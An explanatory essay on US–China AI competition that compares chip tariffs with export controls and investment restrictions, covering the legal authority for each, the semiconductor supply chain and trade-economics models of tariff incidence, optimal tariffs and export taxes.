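# Tariffs or Targeted Restrictions in a Race for Advanced AI

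## Tariffs, targeted restrictions and the race in AI

The United States and China are competing to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence, and trade policy is part of the competition. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors. A few companies in a few countries make those processors and the machines that produce them, so a government's trade policy can change how much computing power its own companies and its rival have. A government can tax imports with tariffs, and it can also restrict trade and investment in only the technologies that decide the race.

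### The instruments

A tariff is a tax on imported goods. Most tariffs are a percentage of the goods' value, but the European Commission's glossary entry *Tariff* also includes fixed amounts, such as $100 per ton.

Suppose a US company buys a circuit board from a foreign maker for $100, and the tariff on such boards is 25%. The company, as the importer, finds the board's code in the official tariff schedule and declares its value. Customs and Border Protection checks the paperwork and collects the duty, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *U.S. Tariff Policy* (2025). The rate applies to the price the buyer pays the foreign seller, according to Wiseman's *Tariffs 101* (2025), so the duty is $25. The importer has ten days to pay it, according to USAFacts' *What are tariffs and how do they work?* The foreign maker still receives $100, the Treasury receives $25, and the board has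 cost the importer $125.

The importer pays the tariff but may not bear its whole cost. If the foreign maker cuts its price from $100 to $96 to keep the customer, the 25% duty falls to $24 and the importer pays $120. The buyer's price has then risen by 20% instead of 25%, so the pass-through, the share of the tariff that reaches the buyer's price, is 80%. The importer can also switch suppliers. A domestic maker that charges $115 would lose the sale to a $100 imported board, but wins it if the tariff raises the import's price to $125. The tariff has then protected a domestic producer, but the buyer pays $15 more than before and the Treasury collects nothing.

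Targeted restrictions work by permission instead of price. They come in several forms.

| Restriction | What the government does | Whose business it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Bans sales of a named technology abroad, or requires a licence, depending on the destination, buyer or use | Home companies that sell the technology, and sometimes foreign companies whose products rely on it |
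| List of barred buyers | Names foreign companies that sellers may not supply without a licence | Anyone who sells controlled goods to those companies |
| Import ban | Keeps a named product or supplier out of the home market | Home buyers and the foreign supplier |
| Inbound investment screening | Reviews foreign stakes in home technology companies and can block them | Foreign investors |
| Outbound investment limit | Stops home investors from funding named technologies in the rival country | Home investors |

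*How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, by Bradford, Li and Waxman, treats export controls, investment restrictions and subsidies for domestic chipmakers as the main economic tools in the contest over chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, handles most American export controls. It administers the rules on "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products with military uses (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*). It also keeps the Entity List, the main American list of barred buyers, which needs constant updating because buyers keep finding new middlemen to evade it. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) that the bureau had added no names since October 2025, and it expects the list to lose value as a result.

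The World Trade Organization generally forbids quantity limits as a way to protect domestic industries but permits tariffs for that purpose, according to *Tariffs*, by METI, Japan's trade ministry. Governments that ban chip exports therefore justify the bans on national security grounds.

A tariff mainly changes what a country's own buyers pay, while an export control changes what its rival can get. In a race between two countries, this is the most important difference between them. The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) draws a similar legal distinction between tariffs, which "operate directly on domestic importers to raise revenue for the Treasury", and bans on imports or exports.

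Both policies have side effects. Export controls take customers away from the home companies that sell the technology, as the finance professor Marco Macchiavelli stresses in *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by CSIS. Tariffs can indirectly help the rival. In June 2025, Joseph Webster and Jessie Yin, writing for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, argued that US tariffs on all semiconductor imports would lower prices for China's companies. They do not explain how, but presumably suppliers would look for other customers for the hardware that American buyers no longer wanted at the higher price.

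### Who may impose them in the United States

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports, and Congress has delegated parts of that power to the president in dozens of statutes. In 2025 President Donald Trump turned to a broader law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. He used it to impose tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods peaked at 145% in April 2025. Small businesses and 12 states sued. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that Congress delegates its tariff power explicitly and with limits, and that IEEPA never mentions tariffs or duties.

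Within hours the White House had brought tariffs back under another law, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, as Global Trade Alert (2026), a monitoring service, recorded. Thompson Coburn (2026), a law firm, gives the rate as 10% and the term as 150 days, ending on 24 July. The Court of International Trade declared those tariffs unlawful too, in May, though it did not order customs to stop collecting them from everyone, and the government appealed. By then two older laws were carrying most of the policy:

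- Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 covers imports that threaten national security. It is the basis for tariffs on single products such as steel, cars and, since January 2026, certain chips, at 25% with a carve-out for US data centres that Stan (2026) describes in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*.
- Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 covers foreign practices that the US government finds unfair. Since 24 July 2026 it has supported duties of 10% or 12.5% on goods from some 60 economies that, in Washington's view, fail to keep out products of forced labour. Semiconductors are exempt, according to Reed Smith's *Trump 2.0 tariff tracker*.

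More tariffs may follow under Section 301. In November 2026 the USTR (2026), the office that runs American trade negotiations, found that 14 economies maintain unfair excess manufacturing capacity. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists the proposed maximum rates: 20% for China, 15% for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union, and 35% for Vietnam. None of these tariffs was in effect in early December. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, argues that they would set back American efforts to reduce excess capacity.

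The ruling did not affect targeted restrictions. IEEPA still allows a president to prohibit imports or exports outright in an emergency, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides permanent legal authority for export controls. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), a Congressional Research Service report, reviews that act and other export control statutes. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government may block or license the sale of a chip to China but may not impose an export duty on it.

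### The hardware behind an AI data centre

An AI data centre is full of servers, and the costly part of each server is its AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's leading AI chips. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes its chips. The American lead in design therefore depends on plants that are mostly in Taiwan. TSMC is also building plants in Arizona and has committed a total of $165 billion to the United States.

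China's nearest equivalent is the foundry SMIC. Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. Esposito and Sergi (2026) write in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* that SMIC has reached 7 nanometres and reportedly made some 5-nanometre chips, at high cost and with many defective chips per batch. They judge that TSMC is far ahead.

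AI processors need fast memory beside them. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, make most of that memory, and the American company Micron is the third supplier. Some of this production is also moving to the United States, where SK hynix had a plant under construction in Indiana in August 2026 (pictured in Ma, 2026, *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*).

All of these factories depend on an even smaller group of toolmakers. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the world's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Tokyo Electron of Japan makes equipment that etches the silicon and deposits thin layers on it, and American firms supply other essential tools. Esposito and Sergi call this equipment perhaps the most genuine choke point in the whole competition. China has never been able to buy ASML's best machines, which use extreme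 ultraviolet light. But it has bought many machines of the previous generation, and Dutch sales of advanced lithography equipment to China doubled from 2022 to 2023 and doubled again the year after.

Finished chips are then mounted on circuit boards and built into servers, much of it in Taiwan and Mexico. Mexico is the largest supplier of processors and populated circuit boards combined to the United States by value, according to the Atlantic Council article. The number of populated boards the United States imports more than quintupled between 2021 and mid-2025, which Webster and Yin read as a sign of the growing need for hardware.

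The United States and China therefore both depend on other countries. The United States relies on Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico for hardware that its own companies design. China relies on foreign machines to make advanced chips and, for its best AI chips, on foreign suppliers or whatever SMIC can produce. China also has a choke point in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. It imposed export controls on seven of them in April 2025 and suspended the controls that November.

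An American tariff on AI hardware falls mainly on goods from friendly economies, because the servers do not come from China. An American export control on chipmaking machines still lets China buy them from ASML and Tokyo Electron, which Washington does not govern directly, unless the Netherlands and Japan adopt similar controls. However, Bradford and colleagues note that since October 2022 American rules have covered American-made chip equipment anywhere in the world.

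### Four ways of being ahead

People who argue over which country is winning often mean different things by "winning". It helps to distinguish four measures and judge each relative to the rival.

*Compute* is the computing power available for training and running AI models. A country's compute depends on how many good chips its companies can get and at what price. Researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford University, cited in the Atlantic Council article, estimate that AI chips and other server parts make up about half the cost of training and experiments. At that share, a 25% rise in hardware prices would add about an eighth to the cost of developing a model, if no exemption applied. The upfront bill is much larger, because a company must buy the whole machine even though one model uses up only a fraction of its working life. For this reason, Webster and Yin expect tariffs to hurt new entrants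 most.

The quality of the best models usually rises with compute, but the two can diverge. ChatGPT was reportedly trained on 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek claimed in early 2025 to have matched its results with about 2,000 weaker ones. If better methods can make up for missing chips, an export control that halves a rival's compute will reduce the quality of its models by less than half.

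*Secure chip supply* is a country's ability to keep getting chips during a war, a blockade or a dispute with a supplier. A country can have plenty of compute but an insecure chip supply, as the United States does as long as its AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims.

*Use of AI across the economy* covers factories, hospitals, shops and government offices. Esposito and Sergi see China's strength here, in rapid deployment and the data it generates, which chip counts do not capture. China's latest five-year plan extends a programme called "AI+" across manufacturing, public services and government.

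A single policy can improve one of these measures and worsen another. A chip tariff that leads TSMC to build more in Arizona makes supply more secure, but it raises the price of compute as long as most chips come from abroad. If the tariff also covers laptops and servers, it makes AI more expensive for ordinary businesses. An export control can widen the lead in compute but also give Chinese buyers a reason to finance domestic chipmakers, which would in time strengthen China's supply.

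### Who argues for what

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is the most prominent advocate of tariffs as a way to rebuild the chip industry. "If you build here, you don't pay", he said of the planned policy in a television interview reported in The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). On this view, the tariff is a threat to companies that produce elsewhere, and it succeeds if companies such as Samsung and SK hynix find an American factory cheaper than years of duties. Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* reports technology groups' warning that more expensive hardware would slow the building of data centres. Chinese analysts whom Ma interviewed for the state-run Global Times also doubt that tariffs alone can move such an international industry, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

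Security specialists and members of both parties in Congress make the case for export controls. In the CSIS debate, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman reply to Macchiavelli that the controls should be judged by whether China would advance faster without them, not by lost sales. They believe it would, because Chinese developers pay double the market price for smuggled chips and Chinese chipmaking tools remain behind despite heavy state investment. They concede that the time gained is valuable only if the United States uses it to invest. Members of Congress who share their view have tried to take some of the authority over chip exports away from the White House. The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee advanced in January 2026, would let Congress block individual export licences for advanced chips.

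Others want both tariffs and targeted restrictions, in different proportions. Esposito and Sergi call a defence built on export controls and tariffs "necessary but insufficient" and would add steady public research funding and closer coordination with allies. The Atlantic Council article accepts tariffs aimed at China, opposes them on allies, and pairs export controls with subsidies for American factories. The Trump administration also uses both, but it is planning wider chip tariffs while relaxing controls on the sale of some Nvidia chips to China.

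The case against both instruments comes from two sets of critics. Macchiavelli calls export controls a self-inflicted wound because they push China to become independent of American suppliers, which reduces American leverage. He also doubts that subsidies for companies such as Intel would be money well spent. Nvidia has lobbied against tighter controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said China could be a $50 billion annual market for the company. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposed the emergency tariffs in court and puts their cost at about $1,000 per American household in 2025. Cato objects to the cost and to the president's claim of power, and neither objection depends on there being a race in AI.

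Much of the disagreement between these camps is about timing. A chip factory takes years to build, so even a successful tariff raises American costs well before it secures supply. An export control takes effect immediately but becomes less effective as the rival finds substitutes. People who expect the next two or three years to settle the race therefore have reason to prefer export controls, while those who expect it to last for decades have more reason to care where the factories are.

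## Economic theory of a tariff as a tax on imports

Arguments about chip tariffs often depend on who pays them. In theory, foreign manufacturers, American data centres or both can bear the cost, and a few measurable quantities determine the split.

### How the burden splits

A foreign seller's share of a tariff depends on what else it can do with its goods. When the United States taxes imports of a type of circuit board, American companies buy fewer of those boards. A foreign maker that can easily sell its boards elsewhere will keep its price the same, and American buyers will bear the whole tariff. A maker with a specialised factory and no other customers will bear part of the tariff by cutting its price to keep its American customers.

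The split depends on two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in quantity that follows a 1% change in price. Let ε be the elasticity of foreign export supply and η the elasticity of the home country's demand for imports. A small tariff t raises the buyers' price by b per cent and lowers the sellers' price by s per cent, with b + s = t. Buyers reduce their purchases by η × b, and sellers reduce their shipments by ε × s. These are the same goods, so the two amounts must be equal, which gives:

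pass-through = b / t = ε / (ε + η)

If both elasticities are 2, a 10% tariff raises the buyers' price by 5% and lowers the sellers' price by 5%. If the elasticity of foreign supply, ε, is 8 and the other elasticity is still 2, the buyers bear 8 of the 10 points. As foreign supply becomes more elastic, pass-through approaches 100%.

This model assumes many competing sellers. Gopinath and Neiman (2025), in *The Incidence of Tariffs*, analyze a single exporter that sets its own price. The exporter absorbs part of a tariff if its unit costs fall when it produces less, or if it prefers a smaller profit margin to a smaller market share. If its unit costs and percentage markup are both constant, it passes on the whole tariff but still loses sales. Gopinath and Neiman estimate that pass-through of the 2025 US tariffs was 94%.

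Who would bear the tariff is harder to judge for AI chips. Factories are full and take years to expand, so world supply hardly responds to price, which by itself would make sellers bear most of the tariff. But sellers can ship the same chips to data centres in other countries. Suppose the United States buys half of a fixed world supply, and buyers elsewhere take 2% more for every 1% fall in price. A 1% price cut then diverts 2% of the American supply abroad, so ε is 2, and sellers would bear a good part of the tariff unless American demand were very inelastic.

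*Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026), published by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, assumes pass-through close to 100% because the supply chain is concentrated and American buyers have no domestic alternative. The lack of alternatives is a good reason for this assumption, since it makes η small. Concentration is a weaker reason, because a dominant seller with a large margin can absorb a tariff.

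### The optimal tariff

A country that buys a large share of the world's supply of something can gain from a tariff, much as a big supermarket gains by pressing its suppliers for discounts. Suppose it imports 100 boards at $100 each and ε is 4, so that ordering 1% more pushes the price up by 0.25%. The 101st board costs $100.25, and the other 100 boards now cost 25 cents more each. The extra board has therefore cost the country $125.25. No single importer takes this into account, because each one sees only the price of its own boards. A tariff of about 25% makes importers pay the full cost, and 25% is one quarter, or 1/ε. The general rule for the tariff that maximises national income is:

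t* = 1 / ε

*The Economics of Tariffs* (Ossa and Redding, 2026) explains why a small tariff benefits the importing country whenever ε is finite. The foreign discount applies to every unit the country still imports. The tariff also creates waste, because home producers make some boards at a higher cost than the world price and some buyers go without boards they value above that price. This waste starts from zero and grows with the square of the tariff, so doubling the tariff quadruples it. Above a tariff of 1/ε, each increase costs the country more than it brings in.

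If pass-through is complete, foreign sellers have not cut their prices. In the competitive model, that happens only when ε is infinite, which makes the optimal tariff, 1/ε, zero. Combining the two formulas gives 1/ε = (1 − P) / (ηP), where P is pass-through. If P is 94% and η is 2, the optimal tariff is about 3%, far below the 25% that the United States charges on some chips.

Costinot and Werning (2026), in *Should We Tax Trade?*, cite much higher model-based estimates of the optimal tariff, with medians of around 60% in one study and 160% in another. Those studies used the response of foreign prices to other shocks to infer how they would respond to a tariff. Pass-through studies are better evidence because they use data on actual tariffs, but they compare taxed goods with untaxed ones. They would therefore miss a rise in the price of American exports, which would also benefit the country.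 For this reason, Costinot and Werning warn that full pass-through does not prove the optimal tariff is zero. Their warning probably matters more for a tariff on all imports than for one on chips alone.

The rule also assumes that the government can raise its other revenue without distorting behaviour. Kocherlakota (2025), in *Optimal Tariffs When Labor Income Taxes Are Distortionary*, drops that assumption. When public spending needs are large, the best tariff is below 1/ε if demand for imports rises faster with income than demand for other goods, and above 1/ε if it rises more slowly.

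National income is a poor guide to the AI race because the race is about relative position. If sellers absorb part of a 25% chip tariff, some of the discount would come out of American profits, since the seller of AI chips is often Nvidia, an American company. Unless sellers can charge Americans less than everyone else, the lower price also benefits data-centre builders in other countries, including China, as the Atlantic Council article warned. At that common price, American builders pay 25% more than builders abroad for the same taxed hardware, however the burden splits.

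### Why a tax on imports is also a tax on exports

In 1936 the economist Abba Lerner showed that a uniform tariff on imports has the same effects as a uniform tax on exports. Producers respond to the price of imported goods relative to exported ones. A 25% tariff makes imports 25% more expensive at home, which draws workers and capital out of export industries and into industries that compete with imports. A 20% export tax leaves exporters with $80 of every $100 foreign customers pay. This also raises the price of imports relative to exports by 25%, so workers and capital move the same way.

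A tariff also makes American exports less competitive through the exchange rate. When Americans buy less from abroad, foreigners earn fewer dollars to spend on American goods. The dollar therefore tends to rise, which makes American exports more expensive for foreigners. Gopinath and Neiman note that the dollar rose after the 2018–2019 tariffs but fell in 2025, probably because other forces outweighed the effect of the tariffs.

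Although the US Constitution forbids export taxes, a general tariff works much like one. *Lerner Symmetry* (Costinot and Werning, 2018) shows that this equivalence can fail when foreigners own assets in the country that imposes the tariff, or when multinational companies have market power, and both conditions hold in the United States.

A tariff on chips alone would change the dollar's value less than a tariff on all imports, and it would harm exports mainly by raising costs for American companies that use chips. CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* says the American advantage is in selling AI services abroad, not in manufacturing chips. If that is right, a chip tariff would protect chip manufacturing at the expense of the stronger AI services industry.

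### Tariffs on inputs

An industry that buys taxed inputs can lose from tariffs even when a tariff protects its own product. Economists capture this with the *effective rate of protection*, the percentage change in an industry's value added, which is the price of its product minus the cost of its inputs. If T is the tariff on the product, t the tariff on its inputs, and a the inputs' share of the product's price before any tariffs, then:

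effective protection = (T − a × t) / (1 − a)

If an American company builds a server from $60 of imported parts and sells it for $100, it keeps $40. A 10% tariff on imported servers lets it charge $110 and keep $50, which is 25% more than before, so its effective protection is 25%. Adding a 25% tariff on parts raises their cost to $75 and leaves the company with $35. Its effective protection is then minus 12.5%, and it would be better off with no tariffs. Ossa and Redding write that governments have historically set lower tariffs on parts than on finished goods for this reason.

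Customs also charges the duty on a product's full value each time it enters the country. A processor that enters the United States, goes to Mexico for assembly into a server and comes back could be taxed twice unless the rules prevent it.

AI developers are even more exposed than the server company because their T is zero. They sell access to their models over the internet, where no tariff raises the price of a foreign competitor's model. They also buy large amounts of hardware. If a developer spends $40 of every $100 of revenue on imported hardware, a 25% tariff cuts its value added by 17%, from $60 to $50. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* describes even moderate chip tariffs as a tax on American AI ambitions.

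For the economy as a whole, imports matter less. Ossa and Redding cite estimates that ending all US foreign trade would cost between 2% and 8% of GDP. That loss is modest for such an extreme step because Americans spend only about a tenth of their income on imports. They add that the loss can be much larger when a country depends on an imported input with few substitutes, such as oil. Advanced chips are similar. The United States makes 12% of the world's semiconductors, according to ITIF's *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026), so most buyers cannot simply switch to a domestic supplier.

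### The cost in months of delay

CCIA estimates that computing equipment makes up 78% of spending on data centres and that the United States imports 80% of that equipment. Imported chips, servers and related hardware are therefore 62.4% of a data centre's cost. If buyers bear the whole of a 25% tariff on this hardware, a data centre costs 15.6% more (0.624 × 0.25).

A company with a fixed budget can then buy only 1/1.156 of what it planned, which is 13.5% less. If its purchases would otherwise double every year, it needs about two and a half months of growth to get back to the planned level. If they would triple every year, it needs about 1.6 months. For purchases that grow by a factor g each year, the formula is:

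delay in months = 12 × ln(1.156) / ln(g)

This is an illustration, not a forecast, and the fixed budget is its most important assumption. The delay changes a good deal if companies find more money or decide to spend less:

| Response of the budget | Change in annual purchases | Delay if purchases double yearly | Delay if purchases triple yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 15.6%, covering the whole cost | None | None | None |
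| Rises 7.8%, covering half | −6.7% | 1.2 months | 0.8 months |
| Stays fixed | −13.5% | 2.5 months | 1.6 months |
| Shrinks by 10% | −22% | 4.3 months | 2.7 months |

CCIA expects the largest cloud companies, which build with their own cash, to respond to the tariff by slowing later projects, and rarely by cancelling one already under way. It expects more cancellations from developers that borrow, because their owners typically count on returns of 11% to 19% a year and the tariff would use up most of that margin. This loosely compares a one-off cost with an annual return, but indebted developers are less able to absorb a shock.

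The delay is not very sensitive to the import share that CCIA assumes. CCIA used 80%, the midpoint of a World Trade Organization range of 70% to 90%, and across that range the delay with a fixed budget and yearly doubling runs from 2.2 to 2.8 months. Stan considers the import share the assumption that most affects CCIA's estimate, and points out that the association's members would pay the tariff.

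The delay applies to new purchases. Chips already in use keep running, so a country's total compute would fall behind more slowly at first. With steady growth, the delay would stay at two and a half months instead of lengthening each year. But China would not pay the American tariff, so any delay would directly shorten the American lead in compute.

For now the cost is mostly hypothetical. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that computer processing units worth $143.2 billion entered the United States in the first half of 2026 almost free of the chip tariff because of the data-centre exemption. Ending that exemption could expose imports on this scale to the tariff.

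### The case for protecting a chip industry

The best arguments for a tariff accept that it raises prices today and claim that the country gets something worth more later.

The oldest of them is the infant-industry argument. A new industry has high costs because its workers and managers lack experience, so established foreign competitors can undersell it. A temporary tariff gives the industry time to gain that experience. Ossa and Redding set out the tests that economists have added since John Stuart Mill popularised the idea in 1848. The industry must eventually survive without protection. Its later profits must make up for its early losses and for what buyers lost by paying more in the meantime. There must also be a reason private investors will not finance the early losses. A company that keeps everything it learns can borrow against its future profits, so the argument depends on a market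 failure, such as knowledge that spreads to other companies without payment.

Chipmaking looks like a good candidate for protection, because a factory's costs fall steeply as its engineers find the causes of defects. Economists call this learning by doing. In *Import Protection as Export Promotion* (1984), Paul Krugman showed how such learning could turn a protected home market into an advantage abroad. In his model, a home company and a foreign company compete in several countries, and each one's costs fall as it produces more. The home government shuts the foreign company out of the home market. The home company sells more, so its costs fall, while the foreign company sells less, so its costs rise. The home company can then win customers in other countries, which lowers its costs further.

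Richard Baldwin and Krugman later tested the idea on 16K memory chips, over which American and Japanese companies competed from 1978 to 1983. They built a model with strong learning effects, chose its parameters to match the actual competition, and ran it again with the Japanese market open to imports. In that run, the Japanese companies could not compete even in Japan. In the model, protection created an export industry, as Krugman's theory predicted, but Japan lost more from it than it gained. A government that cares about winning an industry may still choose protection, but it should expect a net loss.

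Two findings weaken the argument for today's chips. First, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1994 that semiconductor companies learn about three times as much from their own production as from the same amount of a competitor's, and that knowledge spreads between countries as easily as within them. Companies keep much of what they learn, so they have a reason to invest without government help. A good part of the rest goes to foreigners. Second, Ossa and Redding cite a 2025 study by Bartelme and colleagues, which found that many manufacturing industries become more productive as they grow, but that even ideal industrial policy would bring small gains.

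The United States also differs from Japan in the 1970s because TSMC, the company with the most experience making advanced chips, brings that experience to Arizona. A tariff that moves TSMC's production there may change where learning takes place more than how much learning occurs.

Security of supply is a stronger argument for a tariff on AI hardware. Taiwan has 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, according to CCIA. A blockade would hurt the armed forces, hospitals and car factories as well as the companies that buy chips there. Each buyer considers only its own risk, so the country as a whole relies too much on Taiwan. A tax on those imports could correct this, just as a carbon tax corrects pollution. In Costinot and Werning's framework, the right tariff equals the harm that one more imported chip causes to national security. Nobody has a reliable figure for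 that harm, but it could be large.

### Subsidies as the more direct instrument

A good reason to support an industry may not justify a tariff. Costinot and Werning compare using trade policy for a domestic problem to "acupuncture with a fork". In the 1960s and 1970s, Jagdish Bhagwati, Harry Johnson and Max Corden developed the targeting principle, the principle that a government should use the policy that acts most directly on the problem it wants to solve.

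Suppose a country uses 1,000 boards a year, all imported at $100 each, and its government wants domestic companies to make 200 of them, which they can do for $115 each. A 15% tariff achieves this, but it raises the price of all 1,000 boards to $115. If users still buy the same number, they pay $15,000 more, of which $3,000 covers the higher cost of the domestic boards and $12,000 goes to the Treasury as duty on the other 800. In practice, some users would stop buying boards. A subsidy of $15 per domestic board would get the same 200 boards made for $3,000, and users would still pay $100 each.

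For AI the difference matters because the users of compute are the companies the government wants to help. A tariff raises the price of compute from the first day, while a production subsidy leaves it unchanged as the new factories are built. The aim of a secure supply is to have more chips in a crisis, and buying fewer beforehand does not help with that. A tariff would be the direct instrument if the government simply wanted fewer foreign chips in the country.

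The United States already has a subsidy of this kind. According to SEMI, a chip industry association, it is a refundable tax credit worth 35% of qualifying investment in factories for chips and chipmaking equipment. Under current law, construction must begin by 31 December 2026 to qualify. SEMI is lobbying for an extension and has an interest in calling the credit a success, but letting it lapse while planning wider chip tariffs would replace a more direct policy with a less targeted one.

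The targeting principle favours domestic policies only for domestic problems. A government cannot tax or subsidise companies in a foreign country, so trade policy may be the most direct way to influence what happens there. For this reason, Costinot and Werning accept that tariffs can serve geopolitical aims, as long as they change the prices foreigners receive. This argument could justify a tariff on Chinese goods whose sales finance China's AI industry, but it offers little support for a tariff on servers from Taiwan and Mexico.

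### Public money and the threat of a tariff

Advocates of tariffs reply that subsidies cost public money, while tariffs raise it. The money for a subsidy has to come from other taxes, which do damage of their own, and legislators may refuse to provide it. Lashkaripour and Lugovskyy (2022) treat trade taxes as a second-best policy for governments that are reluctant to subsidise industry. The same dispute arose in the early United States. According to *A Second-Best Argument for Low Optimal Tariffs*, Alexander Hamilton wanted moderate tariffs together with subsidies, while Thomas Jefferson and James Madison opposed the subsidies and favoured higher tariffs.

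A tariff is an inefficient tax. Ossa and Redding point out that it distorts both what people buy and what companies produce, and that it falls on a narrow base, so the rate must be high to raise a given sum. Exemptions narrow the base further. American Action Forum's *A Semi Semiconductor Tariff* estimates that trade deals alone would cut the revenue from a 25% chip tariff by about two-thirds, and that very generous exemptions for particular uses would cut it by about nine-tenths. Exempting AI developers would therefore mean giving up much of the revenue.

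The second reply, from Lutnick, is that a threatened tariff may attract factories without ever being charged. His plan would exempt suppliers that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. If every supplier commits, users pay no duty and the Treasury pays no subsidy. Costinot and Werning's formulas do not include such threats, so the targeting principle does not settle the matter.

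Whether the tariff threat is large enough to work depends largely on which price customs taxes. CCIA puts TSMC's production costs in Arizona 50% above those in Taiwan. A 25% duty on TSMC's own price would not close that gap, but the same duty on the price of a finished AI chip might. Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in its 2025 financial year, so a chip that sells for $100 costs it about $25. Making the chip in Arizona would add at most $12.50 to that cost, while the duty would be $25.

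Companies must also believe that the US government would carry out the threat and keep the tariff in place until a factory has paid for itself. That is hard to believe when the tariff would mainly hurt American AI companies. When the government first taxed advanced chips in January 2026, it exempted the data centres that buy most of them.

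## Economic theory of restricting specific technologies

Under an export control, American data centre operators can still buy chips at the world price. The direct cost falls on the companies that lose foreign customers, and the control's effect depends on how much the rival needs the goods it can no longer buy.

### Export restrictions as market power

A country that makes most of the world's supply of a good can gain by selling less of it at a higher price. Competing exporters will not do this on their own, because a company that raises its price alone loses customers to the others. An export tax raises all their prices at once.

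Suppose American companies make a chip for $100 and compete until they charge $100. In this section, η is the elasticity of foreign demand for the chip. If they pay a price p, the country earns p − 100 on each chip. Raising p by 1% brings in 1% of p more on every chip still sold, but loses the earnings on η per cent of the chips. The two effects balance when p = η × (p − 100), which gives:

revenue-maximising export tax = 1 / (η − 1) of the domestic price

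If η is 3, the tax is 50% and foreigners pay $150. The formula only works when η is above 1, because otherwise the country could always earn more by charging more.

A government that also wants to weaken the buyer should go further. Sturm (2022), in *A Theory of Economic Sanctions as Terms-of-Trade Manipulation*, works out how much further. Let w be the number of dollars the government would give up at home to cost the rival one dollar. For a good with a constant elasticity, Sturm's result amounts to:

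export tax = (1 + w) / η of the price the rival pays

When w is zero, this is the same tax as before, since $50 is a third of $150. Once w reaches η − 1, the tax equals the whole price, so nobody has a reason to export and the tax is effectively a ban. The table shows the calculations for η = 3 and a rival that would buy 1,000 chips at $100.

| Policy | Price to the rival | Chips sold | Gain to the exporting country | Loss to the rival's buyers |
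|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $100 | 1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Revenue-maximising tax | $150 | 296 | $14,800 | $27,800 |
| Best tax if w = 1 | $300 | 37 | $7,400 | $44,400 |
| Ban, best if w = 2 | – | 0 | $0 | $50,000 |

A 50% tax makes the exporting country richer and the rival poorer, as long as the rival does not retaliate. Raising the tax above 50% harms the rival more but reduces the government's revenue.

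The example assumes that exporters make no excess profit at $100. Nvidia charges about four times what its chips cost to make, so it already collects much of the money an export tax could raise, and a ban would reduce its profits. The revenue argument for chip controls is therefore weak, and the case for them has to rest on security.

Sturm also explains why a government should treat exports and imports differently. A foreign seller that loses a customer loses at most the price it would have received, but a foreign buyer that loses a supplier can lose far more than the price if the good is essential to something much more valuable. With constant elasticities, as a government becomes more determined to harm its rival, it should ban its own exports one after another, but no imports until it is ready to end all trade. In the AI race, this favours export controls over tariffs on Chinese goods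 as a way to hold China back. But if China can get an adequate substitute at some price, its loss cannot exceed the extra cost of that substitute.

The elasticity also depends on what other countries do. A buyer that one country refuses can buy from another, so a country acting alone has less market power than a coalition. The Dutch toolmaker ASML made 29% of its 2023 sales to customers in China, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. That revenue gives the Netherlands a strong reason to keep selling.

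### When a quantity limit beats a tax

Sturm proves that in competitive markets, a government that knew exactly what foreign buyers would pay could get the same result from taxing chips or limiting their number. But Washington does not know how much Chinese companies would pay.

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares taxes with quantity limits under uncertainty. Suppose the government can tolerate 1,000 chips going to the rival and sets a tax that it expects to hold sales at that number. If demand turns out stronger, buyers might pay the tax and take 1,500. A limit would have held sales at 1,000 and let the price rise. Misjudging demand matters little if every chip does about the same harm, but it matters a great deal if the extra 500 chips let the rival train a model that it could not have trained otherwise.

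Let h be how steeply the harm from each additional chip rises, and b how steeply the price that buyers will pay falls with each additional chip. Let σ² be the variance of the government's error about that price. If both relationships are straight lines, Weitzman's formula becomes:

advantage of a tax over a limit = σ² × (b − h) / 2b²

A limit is therefore better when h is larger than b. Weitzman's planner counts the buyers' gains, but a government trying to hold back a rival does not. Without those gains, the same calculation gives −σ² × h / 2b². A limit is then better whenever h is above zero, provided the exporting country collects the higher price that scarcity brings. If smugglers collect it, the advantage shrinks or disappears.

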